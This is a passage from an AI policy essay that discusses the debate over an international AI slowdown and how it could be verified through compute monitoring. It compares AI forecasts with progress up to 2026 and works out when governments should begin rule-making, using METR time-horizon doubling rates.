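The larger disagreement is about whether a much longer slowdown is possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, which is longer than the US lead over China, so the two countries would have to agree on it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, because they do not yet exist.

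Those means would have to include monitoring, since neither country would slow down for long without evidence that the other had. A waiting period would be hard to verify, because an inspector would need to know which model each research team was using and for what. Lifland's group prefers limits on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Inspectors could count the chips, but companies also use the same chips to serve customers, so inspectors would need to see what the chips were being used for.

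### Planning from forecasts

Governments could also prepare for an ability before it arrives if they knew roughly when to expect it. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
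| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |
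| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

These misses probably share a cause, which makes them less damning than they look. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the two trends. That one wrong assumption could have led him to underestimate progress in nearly every forecast of ability. Governments could now make the opposite mistake if they assume that the faster trend will continue and it doesn't. Todd also scored his own predictions,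 and none of the questions in the table covered how often agents would cause harm. The correct forecast about the economy is a reason not to infer large real-world effects from test scores.

The record is a good reason to tie plans to measured abilities rather than dates. A government that had chosen December 2026 to introduce rules for agents with a three-hour horizon at 80% success would have been eight months late. If it had prepared the rules to start when METR measured that horizon, it could have introduced them in April.

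The lag formula shows how early a government should start. Suppose it needs 12 months to make a rule and wants the rule in force before agents can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours. At a four-month doubling time, horizons grow eightfold in 12 months, so the government should start when they reach 20 hours. METR's November update put the best agent at about 40 hours, or a working week, which is two doublings short of 160. If the government started at that point, the rule would arrive about four months late at a four-month doubling time, or two months early at a seven-month one. Horizon estimates are often wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which would shift the date agents reach 160 hours by a full doubling time, so a government that waited for a precise forecast could easily start too late.
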